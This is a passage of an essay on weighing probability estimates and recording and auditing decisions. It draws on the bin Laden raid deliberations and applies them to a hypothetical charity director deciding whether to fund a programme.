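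Friedman and Zeckhauser think his fifty-fifty was too low. They imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who can't tell the urns apart and draws from one of them has a 60% chance of getting a red marble. If he acts as though the chance were lower, he is treating the 40% urn as more likely, even though he has no reason to. In the same way, a decision-maker who finds several estimates equally credible should average them. Averaging 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% gives 69%. More credible estimates should get more weight.

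In this view, Obama gave too much weight to the lowest estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser say the lowest one came from a team instructed to be sceptical, so it deserved less weight than the others. Hickok doesn't mention this instruction, and her figures for the review team are higher, so the two accounts may describe different reviews. The CIA team leader, who had led the hunt, also had reasons to be biased. Dropping only the sceptical team's 40% raises the average to 78%, but dropping the team leader's 95% as well lowers it to 70%. A decision-maker who discounts partisan estimates on one side should therefore check whether those on the other side should be discounted too.

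Friedman and Zeckhauser also explain that a decision-maker should express caution through the losses she assigns, not by adjusting the probability. If the fund's director estimates a probability of 0.70, lowers it to 0.60 to be safe and then applies a burden of 0.67, she has counted the losses from failure twice and will refuse a programme she should fund.

Averaging estimates works only when everyone has seen the same evidence. In one of their examples, two analysts each start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises his estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises hers to 40%. The average is 35%, but each would have given a higher estimate after hearing what the other knew. If the two signs are independent, multiplying the starting odds by both likelihood ratios gives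 a probability of 84%. The fund's director should therefore make sure her advisers have shared their facts before she averages their estimates.

In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay says instead that Obama was acknowledging that he had to decide without knowing, not stating a probability of 0.5. Obama's complaint that the meeting had produced "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" supports this reading. But a person who decides without knowing still has to judge roughly how likely he is to be right, and Obama would presumably not have sent helicopters into Pakistan for a 2% chance of being right.

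Using 50% instead of 69% made no difference to the decision, because someone who orders a raid at 50% would also order it at 69%. Leaving aside the risk that the raid itself would go wrong, acting at 50% makes sense if letting bin Laden escape is at least as bad as raiding the wrong house. The fund's director has a burden of 0.67, so she would refuse funding at 50% but grant it at 69%.

### Acting or waiting

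A president who hears "70%" also needs to know whether waiting a month would help. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts state separately how far their estimate might move in a given time. For example, they might expect a 35% chance of proof that bin Laden was there, a 15% chance of proof that he wasn't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The possible future estimates have to average out to the present one:

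$$0.35 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0 + 0.50 \times 0.70 = 0.70$$

If they averaged 0.80, the analysts would already expect to become more confident, and should raise their estimate now.

In April 2011, delaying the raid on bin Laden's compound offered little benefit. Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid, and Nicholas Rasmussen, then a White House official, recall two reasons in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* (2021). CIA director Leon Panetta said that officials were probably near the limit of what they could learn soon. The helicopters also needed dark nights and cool air, and after mid-May the heat would have delayed the raid by about four months. Allison's *How It Went Down* (2012) adds that most ways of learning more also increased the risk that bin Laden would notice.

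The people who doubted the plan improved the raid, even though they lost the argument. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, advised against it, partly because he feared that Pakistani troops would surround the compound. Obama insisted that the Americans be able to fight their way out, and the planners added helicopters and troops. If the fund's director decides to pay for the programme, she can get the same benefit by asking her critics which safeguards they would add.

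### When having to explain helps

The director will have to explain her decision to trustees, donors and staff, but expecting to do so won't necessarily help her decide well. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on people who expect to justify their judgements to someone else. Such accountability can reduce biases in thinking, leave them unchanged or make them worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock says that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

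Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They also must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Someone who knows what the audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it, while someone who doesn't know has to prepare for objections from any direction. After a decision, people have more reason to defend it than to question it.

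Much of this research comes from laboratories, and results may be less favourable in workplaces. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy among staff from several advertising agencies. Having to answer for their choices sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other studies that link accountability to age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance appraisals.

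The fund's director would therefore do better to explain her decision to the head of another charity than to a donor who loves the programme. He agrees before the hearing to question her afterwards, and keeps his own opinion private until then. She has said that the programme looks promising and may feel that she has to stick to that view, so he can tell her at the start that he won't count a change of mind against her.

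### A record on one page

The Abbottabad meetings show how quickly people lose track of how a decision was made. To keep the plan secret, officials worked almost entirely without paper. Ten years later, McRaven recalled that Obama had asked for the separate review of the evidence, but according to Hickok, the CIA ordered it. McRaven and Rasmussen both acknowledge that personal accounts, including their own, may be imprecise about the details.

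One page is enough for the fund, which has less to hide. The format below is a proposal based on the experiments and calculations so far. The example assumes that seven of the ten sites met their targets.

| Entry | What the director writes |
|---|---|
| Burden of proof | 67%, from $2 million lost on a failure and $1 million forgone on a refused success |
| Prior | 40%, from the record of similar programmes |
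| Posterior | 75% |
| Claims that moved it | Seven of ten sites met their targets, which multiplies the odds by about 6.3 |
| What she checked | All ten results, against the sites' own records |
| What she took on trust | The sites' results were independent of one another |
| Strongest losing argument | Three of the successful sites had the same unusually keen manager, so they should count as one |
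| What could still move it | Finding out who managed each site, which would take it to 58% or 81% |
| Prediction | The first new site will meet its target: 63% |
| Decision | Fund |

The posterior is 75% because the director isn't sure that the critics are wrong about the manager. If they are wrong, the probability is 81%, and if they are right, it is 58%. She thinks there is one chance in four that they are right, so the weighted average is 75%.

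Filling in the page may also change what she does next. The 58% figure is below her burden of proof, so the decision depends on something she accepted without checking. A phone call could probably settle it, and she should make that call before she signs.

The director should fill in the first two lines of the page before the hearing and the rest before any results come in. The losing team should approve the wording of its argument, since she has a reason to remember a weaker version. She records what could still change the estimate rather than how confident she is, because people use "confidence" differently. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) notes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define it.

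### Checking the decisions afterwards

If the programme fails, the director may still have decided well, since a quarter of programmes with a 75% chance of working will fail. A success is also weak evidence that she judged the chances well. For example, finding bin Laden at the compound was only about 1.4 times as likely if the true chance was 69% as if it was 50%, so the success of the raid hardly settles which figure was better. To learn how well she decides, the director needs records of many decisions.

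With twenty or thirty of these records, she can check whether the hearings are helping. For each programme whose result she knows, she scores her prior and her posterior by squaring the difference between each estimate and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If this programme works, her prior gets 0.6² = 0.36 and her posterior gets 0.25² ≈ 0.06. If it fails, they get 0.16 and 0.56. If her posteriors don't score better on average than her priors, the hearings are changing her mind without making her more accurate.

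She will mostly see results for programmes she funded, which are the ones she rated at 67% or more, so she can't easily find out whether she was wrong about the others. She can follow refused programmes that found money elsewhere, though these may be the best of the ones she refused. She can also record predictions about things that will happen whatever she decides, such as next year's wage bill at the existing sites.

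A long run of successes can also be a sign that her estimates are wrong. If she funds programmes to which she gives an average 80% chance of success, about one in five should fail. Ten successes in a row would still happen about 11% of the time, but thirty in a row would happen only about 0.1% of the time. A run that long would suggest that she underrates programmes and is probably refusing some good ones.

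To find out whether she favours a team, she can assign the sides by tossing a coin before each hearing and count how often each team wins. If the two teams were equally persuasive, a given team would win at least 28 of 40 hearings by luck about once in 120 times. The coin toss prevents a team from winning more often by picking the stronger cases. She can also check for the same advantage within a single question by having the teams swap sides.

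This count has several weaknesses:

- She would be just as interested if the other team had won 28, and luck would give one team or the other such a record about once in 60 times.
- It misses most moderate advantages. A team that really wins 60% of the time would reach 28 wins out of 40 only about one time in eight.
- Forty hearings could take a small fund ten years, and by then the teams would have changed.
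- A lopsided count doesn't reveal which decisions were wrong. The winning team may find better evidence, and she should want to be moved by that.
- Sincere critics can't take part, because a coin would often make them argue for a programme they oppose.

The director can get an answer sooner by having the teams' claims checked. After each hearing, someone randomly picks a few claims that she took on trust and looks them up. If 3 out of 20 are false, the best guess is that 15% of such claims are false, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Even a small sample can reveal a false claim that decided the outcome, and teams that expect random checks will probably be more careful.

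The head of the other charity can also review the records, and he should read each one before he learns how the programme turned out. A reviewer who knows that a programme failed will find the warning signs obvious. He can judge fairly whether the director answered the strongest losing argument only if he doesn't yet know whether that argument was right.
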